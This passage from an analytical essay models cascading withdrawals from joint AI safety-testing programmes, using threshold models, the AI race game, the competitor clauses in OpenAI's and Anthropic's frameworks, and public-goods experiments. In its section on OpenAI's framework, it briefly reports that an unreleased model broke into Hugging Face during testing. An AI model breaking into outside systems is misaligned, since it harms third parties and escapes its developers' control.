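1. List every contributor's exit condition.
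2. Remove the developer that withdraws first.
3. Count how many other contributors each remaining developer has, and remove every developer whose exit condition is higher than that number.
4. Repeat step 3 until nobody leaves.

If n contributors remain, those with exit conditions of n − 1 or less stay for the next round. The order in which the others leave doesn't affect who remains at the end, because each departure only gives the remaining contributors more reason to leave.

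### Two groups that differ by one developer

Exit conditions can come from differences in cost. Suppose six developers pool incident reports that only members can read. As membership grows from one to six, the pool's value to each member follows the S-curve used earlier: 0.3, 1.2, 3.5, 7.5, 9.3 and 10. A developer that leaves gets nothing, so each member stays as long as the pool is worth more to it than its own cost.

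If the six developers have costs of 0.2, 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9.5, their exit conditions are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. For example, the developer with a cost of 8 stays if four others stay, because the pool is then worth 9.3, but leaves if only three do, because the pool is then worth 7.5.

While all six take part, everyone is content. Then the developer with exit condition 0 leaves, perhaps because new managers close its safety team.

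| Exit conditions of those remaining | Others each one has | Exit condition of the next to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

One departure has led every other developer to leave the programme. If the developer with a cost of 8 had a cost of 7 instead, it would stay if three others did, so the exit conditions would be 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 5. After the same first departure, the developer with exit condition 5 would leave, but the remaining four would stay because each would have three others.

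The average exit condition is 2.5 in the first group and 2.33 in the second, so the average predicts little about whether one withdrawal will lead to others. It can even be misleading. If all six developers needed three others to stay, the average would be 3, which suggests a less committed group than either of these. Yet if one developer left, the other five would stay, because each would still have four others.

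The identity of the first developer to leave also matters. The table shows how many remain at the end.

| Exit condition of the first to leave | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second group | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 5 |

In the first group, the most committed developer does the most damage by leaving, because all the others' decisions depend on its staying. The developer with exit condition 5 is the most likely to leave because another has left, but no other developer's decision depends on it.

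If any of the four developers remaining after the first cascade withdraws, the other three follow. They couldn't easily start again, because none of them would contribute alone. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* points out that Granovetter starts from nobody taking part, whereas Schelling looks for every stable outcome. A group of four and no group at all are both stable here. The procedure above starts from full membership, so it finds the group of four.

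It also treats all members as equally important. Granovetter relaxed this assumption by letting friends count for more than strangers. In simulations, the outcome in which all 100 people riot then became very unstable, and for most settings the most common result was a single rioter. The crowd with one changed threshold was hardly affected and still rarely produced more than five to ten rioters. Among developers, a close competitor may play the role of a friend. If one of the two developers with exit condition 3 in the second group also leaves whenever the developer with exit condition 5 does, the cascade continues past four until everyone has left.

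Real behavior also doesn't follow exit conditions exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. In the riot, somebody who joins a little too early can fill the gap that would have stopped the riot from growing. A developer that leaves for no good reason could restart a stopped cascade in the same way, so the two groups might fare more similarly in practice than their exit conditions imply.

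In this example, only members can read the reports, so no developer gains by leaving a pool with many members. When outsiders benefit too, developers may also leave because the pool has more members than it needs, and an exit condition then describes only the minimum they will accept.

### How an outsider can break a programme

A contributor may lose more than its own cost. While it tests, rivals outside the programme can release products and take its customers. Suppose each contributor loses an amount a to every developer outside. If exactly M developers contribute, each of them gets

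B − c − a(N − M).

If a programme has exactly M members and one leaves, the programme ends. Assuming the competitive losses end with it, everyone then gets a payoff of 0, so the programme stays together only if the expression above is positive.

Suppose a = 3, with the usual values for the rest (B = 10, c = 2, M = 4). With six developers, four of them contributing, each contributor gets 10 − 2 − 6 = 2, and the programme continues. If a seventh developer enters the market and doesn't join, each contributor gets 10 − 2 − 9 = −1, and all four do better to leave, even though none of them has changed its costs, its values or its opinion of the others. All these values are illustrative.

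In this example, a contributor can tolerate two rivals outside but not three. Its exit condition is therefore 3 remaining contributors in an industry of six and 4 in an industry of seven, and it rises by one with every further entrant. If the seventh developer joins the testing instead of staying out, there are five contributors and two outsiders, and each contributor's payoff is 2 again. One of the five could still be tempted to free ride, but not if it realises that the other four would then quit.

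The assumption that competitive losses stop immediately is generous. If one developer left a programme of four and the other three carried on, it would take 3 from each of them, or 9 in total, instead of the 2 it gets by staying. The value of a would have to be below 1.6 for staying to be the better choice for as long as the others carried on.

### The AI race game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a competition in which teams race through a number of development steps to dominate a field of AI. A team that works safely gives up some payoff at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids that loss and moves at a higher speed, s. Each step brings a small benefit, and the first team to finish wins a much larger prize, which teams share if they finish together.

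An unsafe team risks a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. The probability of a setback is r if the team always ignores safety, and r/2 if it ignores safety half the time. At each step, others may also discover its unsafe work, in which case it earns nothing for that step.

Each team follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safely and then copying its rival's last move. A conditionally safe team resembles a developer that withdraws after its rival does. In the main version, 100 teams race in pairs, tend to copy the strategies of teams that do better, and occasionally change strategy at random.

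In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits and costs along the way. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) restates the payoffs compactly. Payoffs are averages per unit of time, so a team that finishes 50 percent faster gets 50 percent more from the same prize. If a safe team that wins alone gets 1, the payoffs are roughly as follows:

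| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − r)s | (1 − r)s/2 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than (1 − r)s/2, which means r > 1 − 1/s. Copying favours safety if safe teams do better on average when half of their opponents are safe and half unsafe, which requires the stricter condition r > 1 − 1/(3s). These two conditions divide short races into three regions.

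| Region | Risk of a setback | Range when s = 1.5 | Better for the teams | What copying leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance zone | r > 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |
| Dilemma zone | Between the two limits | 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Innovation zone | r < 1 − 1/s | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation of short races helps only in the dilemma zone. It changes nothing in the compliance zone and would reduce the teams' payoffs in the innovation zone.

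A published figure gives a rough idea of s. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its most capable models during training uses about 20 percent more computing power. If a rival without such monitoring were 1.2 times as fast and otherwise identical, the dilemma zone would cover risks from 17 to 72 percent.

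Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race, because the rival has a decisive lead by the time the conditional team reacts. In a long race, where the benefits from each step outweigh the distant prize, it works well even if unsafe behavior is hard to detect. The threat to withdraw if others do is therefore least useful when developers believe the finish is near. An earlier version, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, warns that announcing that human-level AI is imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions. It also finds that the dilemma zone extends to higher risks as the number of teams grows, since a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins.

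The model defines social welfare as the average payoff of the teams. Han and colleagues also study setbacks that spread from one team to the others, but they don't count people outside the race. A race in the innovation zone could therefore be good for every company in it and still be bad for the public.

Another objection is that firms plan rather than just imitate. How much this matters depends on the risk. With s = 1.5 and r = 70 percent, an unsafe team gets 0.45 against a safe rival, less than the 0.5 it would get by being safe. This is a stag hunt, so a firm that trusts its rival will stay safe, even though copying would drive the population to unsafe work. With r = 60 percent, the unsafe team gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a firm that plans will be unsafe too. The game changes from one to the other at r = 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 percent here. Foresight alone can therefore preserve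 safety only when the risk is between 67 and 78 percent, the upper part of the dilemma zone. It can also speed up a cascade, because a firm that expects its rivals to withdraw may leave before they do.

### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Several AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. Some of these frameworks include clauses on what the company will do if its rivals are less careful. These clauses are the closest thing to published exit conditions, although they cover a company's own safeguards and not its membership of a joint programme.

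OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not make severe harm much more likely. It would also have to keep its remaining safeguards "at a level more protective".

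A single careless rival is enough to trigger this clause, even if all the others remain careful. In a group of six, that corresponds to an exit condition of 5. But the clause permits a change without requiring one, and its last condition limits how far a cascade could go. That condition most naturally means that OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than those of the rival that triggered the clause. If two companies both had such a clause, neither could use it to drop below the other, so they could not weaken each other's safeguards step by step. A third company without such a limit could still weaken its own further.

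The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. According to Constantin, the company concluded that the old text no longer fitted its systems after an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and its Astra model neared the critical level for hacking ability. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it judged that Astra had reached that level, and its *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 text.

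### Anthropic's change in February 2026

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, contained something like an exit condition of 0, because its promise to pause did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

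Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that the total risk depends on several developers, so if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

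The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's plans include safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and regular public reports on risk. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". An appendix lists three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or contribute to doubling the pace of AI progress.

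| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay development and deployment as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | "Meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it can |
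| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The second commitment again resembles an exit condition of 5 if all six developers have such models, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. The same company can therefore have an exit condition of 0 for some tasks and 5 for others. The most likely situation falls between the first two, with Anthropic facing close rivals, some of them careless. No commitment to delay applies there, though Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover.

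In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He describes the next worry: "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

Anthropic's argument is strongest for tasks that need every developer. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden and prevents little harm if the others carry on. But the first worked cascade supports the critics, because the departure of the developer with exit condition 0 did the most damage. Whether Anthropic or its critics are right depends largely on whether other developers were relying on Anthropic's promise. OpenAI rewrote its own framework six months later, but the reasons it gave concerned its models, not Anthropic's decision, so that revision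 is poor evidence of a cascade.

### Secret withdrawals and false alarms

Granovetter's model assumes complete information, so everyone knows who has joined and who hasn't. Developers know much less about each other. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including some on losing control of AI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This was a small, unannounced withdrawal if the allegation is right, and a false alarm otherwise.

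A secret withdrawal delays a cascade without preventing it. In the first worked group, if the developer with exit condition 0 secretly stopped contributing, the other five would stay as long as they believed it was still taking part. They would continue to contribute in full to a pool of reports that was worth less than they thought, and would lose time they could have spent looking for a replacement.

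Secrecy makes leaving more attractive too. When all six contributors threaten to stop for good if anyone leaves, even a developer that values next year's payoff at only 20 percent of this year's will stay, provided that the others would notice its departure immediately. If they discover a secret withdrawal with probability d each year, the developer that leaves gets 10 a year instead of 8 until they do, and nothing afterwards. It stays only if

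δ ≥ 1/(1 + 4d),

where δ is the fraction at which it values next year's payoff. When d is 10 percent, δ must be at least 0.71, and when d is 1 percent, at least 0.96. A threat that would deter almost any company from leaving openly may therefore fail to deter an impatient one from leaving secretly.

A false alarm can start a cascade of withdrawals, because developers respond to what they believe. Suppose four developers contribute to the usual programme with M = 4, and one of them suspects that another has secretly stopped. If the suspicious developer stays, it gets 8 if the other is still contributing and −2 if not. If it leaves, it gets 0. It should therefore leave only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other has stopped.

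With competition, the contributor should leave on much weaker suspicion. With a = 3 and six developers in total, staying yields only 2 if the suspicion is wrong. If it is right, three rivals are outside and staying yields −2 − 9 = −11. The contributor should now leave once it is more than 15 percent sure that the suspicion is right.

Suppose that 5 percent of members secretly withdraw in a given year, and that a watchdog accuses 90 percent of those members and, wrongly, 10 percent of the rest. The probability that an accused member has withdrawn is then 32 percent. An accusation would therefore be more likely false than true, but it would still justify leaving the programme if there is competition, though not otherwise. A second, independent accusation with the same error rates would raise the probability to 81 percent.

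Correcting a false alarm does not always bring developers back. In the first worked group, the developer with exit condition 0 would still be contributing, so the others could return one by one once they learned the alarm was false. But if four developers each need three others to contribute and all four leave, none will return alone, even after they all know the alarm was false.

Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects under OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival's behavior has changed the risks before it relaxes its own requirements, so its safeguards stay in place while the facts are unclear. This guards against false alarms but slows its response to real ones. Anthropic's second commitment applies only when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are careful, so doubt alone is enough to suspend it. Anthropic concedes that in many cases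 it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a situation in the appendix applies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. While that is true, competitors will find it hard to provide the evidence that Anthropic's second commitment requires.

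## Check the predictions against experiments, with known and unknown thresholds

The calculations so far have assumed that developers know the threshold and respond to it sensibly. Economists and biologists have tested both assumptions in experiments with people, mostly using a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Groups of six students had to contribute a total of €120, half of their combined money. Each student started with €40 and contributed €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds, the same amounts as in the later version that Milinski and Marotzke divided into subgroups. If a group fell short, its members lost what they had left with a set probability, and nobody got a contribution back.

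### When players know the threshold

Milinski and colleagues set the probability of loss at 90, 50 or 10 percent, with ten groups in each condition.

| Chance of losing the rest | Payoff if each pays €20 | Average payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 percent, failing was the sensible choice, and at 50 percent the students had nothing to gain on average by paying. Only the 90 percent condition resembles the running example, where everybody is much better off if the programme works. Even there, half the groups failed, though narrowly. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, point out that a narrow miss is the worst outcome. If a group stops at €114, each member has paid €19 on average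 and can expect to keep only €2.10, about half of what they could have expected if nobody had paid.

The same game has produced very different success rates elsewhere. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) repeated the 90 percent condition with 324 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73. Every group reached the target, including those whose members started with unequal amounts, from €20 to €60. But the poorest players gave 71 percent of their money and the richest only 47 percent. The experimenters had promised to spend the contributions on planting trees, which may have encouraged people to give.

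Inequality did more damage in an experiment with 240 German students. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) used a 50 percent risk and had a computer make the payments in the first three rounds. In some groups, it took €2 a round from every player. In others, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left half the group poorer than the other half. Some groups could also make two nonbinding announcements of how much they intended to pay.

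| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups in each condition, these differences are uncertain. If inequality had no effect, a gap as large as 5 to 2 in that direction would occur about 17 percent of the time. The contributions within each group are more informative. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich paid more in the later rounds until both halves had contributed about €20 each. In those that failed, the rich had paid €12.83 on average by the end and the poor €18.17. The poor were not willing to make up for the rich's low contributions. Small AI developers might similarly refuse to fill a gap left by a large one.

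Players who can communicate are also less likely to give up. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) let some of their 351 Chinese students answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target, and showed the answers to the group. The risk of loss was again 50 percent.

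| Group size | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | About 10% | About 20% |

Most groups of seven or eleven were behind schedule by the halfway point. Among groups that could not communicate, those that eventually failed stopped trying, and their deficits grew. Groups that could communicate kept paying, and those that failed usually fell only a little short. Wang and colleagues found nearly the same success rates when they repeated the experiment in northern China and with people from 33 countries.

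Theory and experiment differ on when players pay. In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, where successful strategies spread through a population, the winning strategy at high risk is to pay nothing in the first half of the game and a full share in the second. Waiting avoids wasting money on a group that will fail anyway. Real players, however, also treat early payments as a signal. In the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, members of successful groups paid an average of €1.92 in the first round in which they could choose, compared with €1.25 in failing groups.

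### What an unknown threshold does to the incentive

In all these experiments, players knew exactly how much they needed. Now suppose that k other developers contribute and nobody knows the threshold M. If M is k or less, the programme works without one more contributor. If M is k + 2 or more, it fails even with one more. A further contribution therefore changes the result only if the threshold lies exactly one step ahead, so a selfish developer contributes only when

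B × P(M = k + 1) > c.

This is the earlier condition for being pivotal, except that the uncertainty is now about the threshold instead of the other developers' choices. With B = 10 and c = 2, the probability that the threshold is exactly one step ahead must exceed 20 percent.

If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, that probability is 1/6, or about 17 percent, however many others contribute. A contribution costs 2 and is worth 1.67 on average, so staying out is always better. The game then works like the linear one, in which nobody contributes, although all six would get 8 each if they all did.

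A narrower range has almost the opposite effect. If the threshold is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 5, a contribution is worth 3.33 whenever two, three or four others contribute.

| Contributors | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the programme works | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| A contributor's expected payoff if it stays | 8 | 8 | 4.67 | 1.33 | −2 |
| Its expected payoff if it leaves | 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 |

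Having five contributors is now an equilibrium, one more than when everyone knows that the threshold is four. The fifth acts as insurance, and the group's total payoff is only slightly lower (50 instead of 52). Having no contributors is still an equilibrium.

The programme also weakens in steps instead of ending at once. With a known threshold of four, losing one of four contributors gives the other three a reason to leave. Here, if one of five leaves, the other four still do better to stay, and the same is true of the remaining three if a second leaves. Only a third departure gives the last two a reason to quit, and an outsider that joined in time could still save the programme. But avoiding a cascade does not make the programme safe, because with three contributors it will probably fail even though each has good reason to stay.

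This resilience lasts only while the threshold is hidden. If the programme visibly failed with four contributors, everyone would learn that it needs five. All four would then do better to leave, unless an outsider joined quickly.

A group can tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold when the good is more valuable. If the threshold is equally likely to be any of n consecutive numbers, contributing is worthwhile when B/n is greater than c, so n must be below 5 in the example. If B were 13 instead of 10, a contribution would be worth 2.17 even with a threshold anywhere from 1 to 6, and all six developers would contribute. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, proves more generally that, for many probability distributions, more uncertainty raises contributions when the good is valuable enough and lowers them when it is not. McBride's own experiment gave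 the predictions only moderate support. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* shows that enough uncertainty always leads to too little of the good, even when the good is valuable. With B = 13, contributions would collapse once the range covered seven numbers.

Uncertainty about the benefit does much less harm than uncertainty about the threshold. If B is equally likely to be 5 or 15, a developer that cares about its average payoff makes the same choice as if B were 10. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this difference in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Cooperation was unaffected when players didn't know how large the loss would be, but it collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold lay.

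### A dividing line between success and failure

The rule predicts that cooperation should survive as the range of possible thresholds widens, then fail abruptly at some point. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, designed an experiment to find that point.

Each of ten players could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every chip returned €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. The group could not reach the threshold with cheap chips alone, so the decision that mattered was whether to buy expensive ones. Each of these had a net cost to its buyer of €0.95. If the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip raised the chance of avoiding the loss by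 1/w. Buying it was therefore worthwhile only if

15/w ≥ 0.95,

that is, if the range was no wider than 15.8 chips. Five hundred students played, 100 in each condition. They first proposed a target and pledged an amount, neither of which bound them, and then contributed once.

| Threshold in chips | Width of range | Predicted to succeed? | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave what they had pledged |
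|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | Yes | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | No | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | No | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | No | None, though one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

These results strongly support the rule. Cooperation succeeded when the range was 10 chips and failed when it was 20, although the two ranges are similar and the average threshold was the same in every condition. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not lead any group to succeed. Research that reduces uncertainty may therefore seem useless for a long time before it suddenly makes a difference.

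The theory predicts no contributions beyond the dividing line, but people still gave, especially the cheap chips, so they were not purely selfish. In the widest range, most players contributed either nothing or exactly ten chips. Those who gave ten resemble a developer that takes part only in the inexpensive parts of a testing programme.

The last column of the table matters for judging public commitments. Players kept their pledges when keeping them was in their interest. When the range of possible thresholds was widest, they made pledges mainly to encourage others to contribute, and fewer than one in five kept them.

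### When players don't know the odds

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Economists call this risk, and use ambiguity for cases where people don't know the probabilities either. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) compared the two in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*. They had 300 students play Milinski's game, with a certain loss of 90 percent of their remaining money if they fell short of the threshold. In the most ambiguous condition, one student went to another room and arranged 50 balls on a blank grid without knowing why. The arrangement determined the odds of each threshold, and neither the players nor the experimenters saw it before the game began.

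| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that collected at least €120 |
|---|---|
| It was €120 | 10 of 10 |
| It was between €0 and €240, most likely near €120 | 2 of 10 |
| It was equally likely to be anywhere from €0 to €240 | 2 of 10 |
| As in the second row, but with the odds partly unknown | 1 of 10 |
| It was between €0 and €240, with unknown odds | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was certain, seven of the ten groups collected exactly €120, as the equilibrium predicts. Players could propose a group target before the first and sixth rounds, which may explain why these groups did better than Milinski's. In the other conditions, players proposed almost the same targets, close to €120 on average, but then paid much less. Agreement about a target is poor evidence that a group will meet it. Most of the decline in group performance came with the change from certainty to risk. Groups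 did somewhat worse still under ambiguity, but a difference of one or two successful groups in ten is weak evidence by itself.

A group with an uncertain threshold may be right to collect less than €120. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (2014), the published version of the study, calculates that when all thresholds are equally likely, a group does best by collecting €100, which gives it a 46 percent chance of success. Purely selfish players would collect at most €40.

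The finding most relevant to withdrawals is that groups that paid little in the first round caught up later when they knew the threshold, but kept paying little when they faced the widest uncertainty. With unknown odds, one group paid €6 in the first round and only €26 in the whole game, while another began with €14 and reached €118. People seem to compensate for others' low payments when they know the threshold, but match them when they don't. In the questionnaire, 31 percent of players said they had reduced their payments after seeing others pay little, while only 6 percent said they had increased theirs after seeing others pay a lot.

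This is a correlation among a small number of groups, and those that started low may have contained less generous people, though that would not explain why low starters recovered when they knew the threshold. The rule suggests they recovered because a player who knows the threshold can see that a missing payment makes their own necessary. Without knowing the threshold, a player learns much less from a missing payment about whether their own still matters, and can easily conclude that others don't think the effort worthwhile.

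### Warnings that narrow the range

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as it approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, asked whether this information can help a group succeed after starting out uncertain. They ran a ten-round game with 240 people in Australia, in groups of six, and gave each person $40. In three of the four conditions, the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. In two of these three, groups received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

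| Threshold | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The vaguer warning had no reliable effect. The precise one, which placed the threshold within 10 percent of its expected value, significantly raised payments in the second half. Groups that got the precise warning succeeded more than twice as often as groups that got no warning, though with ten groups in each condition this difference could be due to chance. Only two of these ten groups paid the $132, or $22 per member, that would have made them completely safe.

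In a larger experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested the effect of bad news by giving some groups a warning that made the threshold both clearer and higher. The 750 participants played in groups of five, with 40 tokens each and 25 groups in each condition. Because the actual threshold was drawn at random from a range, the researchers counted how many groups reached the middle of that range.

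| Threshold in tokens | Groups that reached 100 | Groups that reached 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | – |
| 50–150 | 80% | – |
| 150 | – | 64% |
| 100–200 | – | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | About 90% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |

The warnings made groups pay more, enough for nearly all to reach the level they had first expected to need. But the warned groups were hardly more likely to reach the new level than groups that had faced an uncertain high threshold from the start. They had paid toward a lower target in the first half and could not or would not make up the difference in the second.

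Even among groups that knew the threshold exactly, more than a third failed when it was 150 tokens, a demanding target that required three quarters of everyone's money. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence of such failure. In both experiments, players could revise their proposals and pledges halfway through the game, and in the larger one only the revised figures predicted what groups would pay. Commitments that developers make before learning how much testing they need may similarly be a poor guide to what they do afterwards.

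### When nobody knows how much AI testing is enough

Some thresholds in a shared testing programme are easy to know. An evaluator can state its budget, or say that it needs four companies' models to keep its findings anonymous. The experiments with known thresholds apply to these tasks, and their results are fairly encouraging, at least when players can communicate and the burden isn't too heavy.

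Developers have no record of similar catastrophes from which to estimate how much testing would prevent one, so they face ambiguity more than risk. They may also disagree widely about how much is needed. If four others contribute, an optimistic developer that is 90 percent sure four are enough sees at most a 10 percent chance that its own contribution will decide the result, so it stays out. A pessimistic developer that is 90 percent sure even six would fail also stays out. Two companies can therefore leave a programme for opposite reasons, and a warning that persuades the optimist to return may confirm the pessimist's choice.

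Asking each developer for less does not solve the problem. If developers could contribute in quarters of a full contribution, at a cost of 0.5 per quarter, the threshold might lie anywhere from 1 to 24 quarters. Each quarter would have a 1 in 24 chance of being decisive, so its expected value would be 0.42, still less than its cost.

However, a small change in the net cost can determine whether anyone contributes. With a threshold equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 6, nobody contributes at a cost of 2. If testing also brings each developer private benefits of 0.5, the net cost falls to 1.5, less than the 1.67 that a contribution is worth, and all six contribute whatever they expect the others to do. When the threshold is very uncertain, making testing useful to the company that does it may therefore be more effective than arguing about how much testing the industry needs.

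Better information about the threshold could help too, but the experiments suggest that it has to be precise and early. Developers learned from the AI Security Institute's warning about cheap hacking tests, for example, that they may need more testing than they had thought, but not how much more. That resembles the vaguer of the two bad-news warnings. Information may also come too late if everyone has already stopped contributing. If the six developers in the example had all stopped because the threshold could be anything from 1 to 6, learning that it was 3, 4 or 5 would not bring them back one at a time, because the first to return would still lose 2. In the experiments, people had continued to contribute substantial amounts under uncertainty, so a warning could increase existing contributions.

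Some of the uncertainty may not be about a threshold. If each additional test makes an accident a little less likely, as in the nearly additive case of rare accidents, there is no threshold for research to find. Research would then not turn the problem into one of coordination, and developers would need some other reason to contribute.

### From students to companies

Participants in these experiments risked small sums. Those in the 2011 study of ambiguity earned about €13 on average, whereas a company's decision about testing can involve millions and usually needs several people's approval. Larger sums do not necessarily make people less cooperative, but companies may have different motives. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, analysed four experiments in China and Spain that lasted about a month each, two of them using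 a game like Milinski's. Material payoffs influenced people's decisions least. Their own sense of what they ought to do usually influenced them most, and what they expected others to do or approve of came in between. If companies give more weight to profit, they may follow the selfish predictions more closely than the students did, and contribute less when the threshold is very uncertain.

Other differences favour companies. They know who their partners are, can negotiate for months and can sign contracts, whereas the students mostly played anonymously and could exchange only a few numbers or answers. The students also had to give up half or three quarters of their money, while the direct cost of testing is a small part of a leading developer's budget. Groups did much better when they had to give up half rather than three quarters, so companies might find a known threshold easier to meet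 than the students did.

The games also differ from the running example. Every euro a student paid left less money to protect, so the benefit of success shrank as contributions grew. In the example, B stays at 10 however much testing the developers do. Students also could not leave the group, though they could pay nothing in one round and pay again in the next. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a missing contribution, which covers only part of how companies would respond to a rival's public and possibly permanent exit.

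These differences make the exact success rates unsuitable as forecasts. At the same 90 percent risk, half of Milinski's groups succeeded and all of the Barcelona groups did, even though both sets of players were ordinary people on the same continent. The direction of the effects is more dependable. Several experiments with different rules found that wide uncertainty about the threshold reduces success, and both studies that compared groups with and without communication found that communication helps.

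None of these games includes competition. A student who paid nothing took no money from those who paid, whereas a developer outside a testing programme may take customers from its members. A group that would keep cooperating in the laboratory could therefore break up in a market, even if every member knew exactly how many members the programme needed.

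## Choose rules that keep a withdrawal from spreading

When one of the four contributors in the running example leaves, the other three each lose 2 for as long as they stay. Members can agree in advance on rules that remove this loss, bring in a replacement or make leaving less attractive. The table shows how several rules change what a developer gains by contributing.

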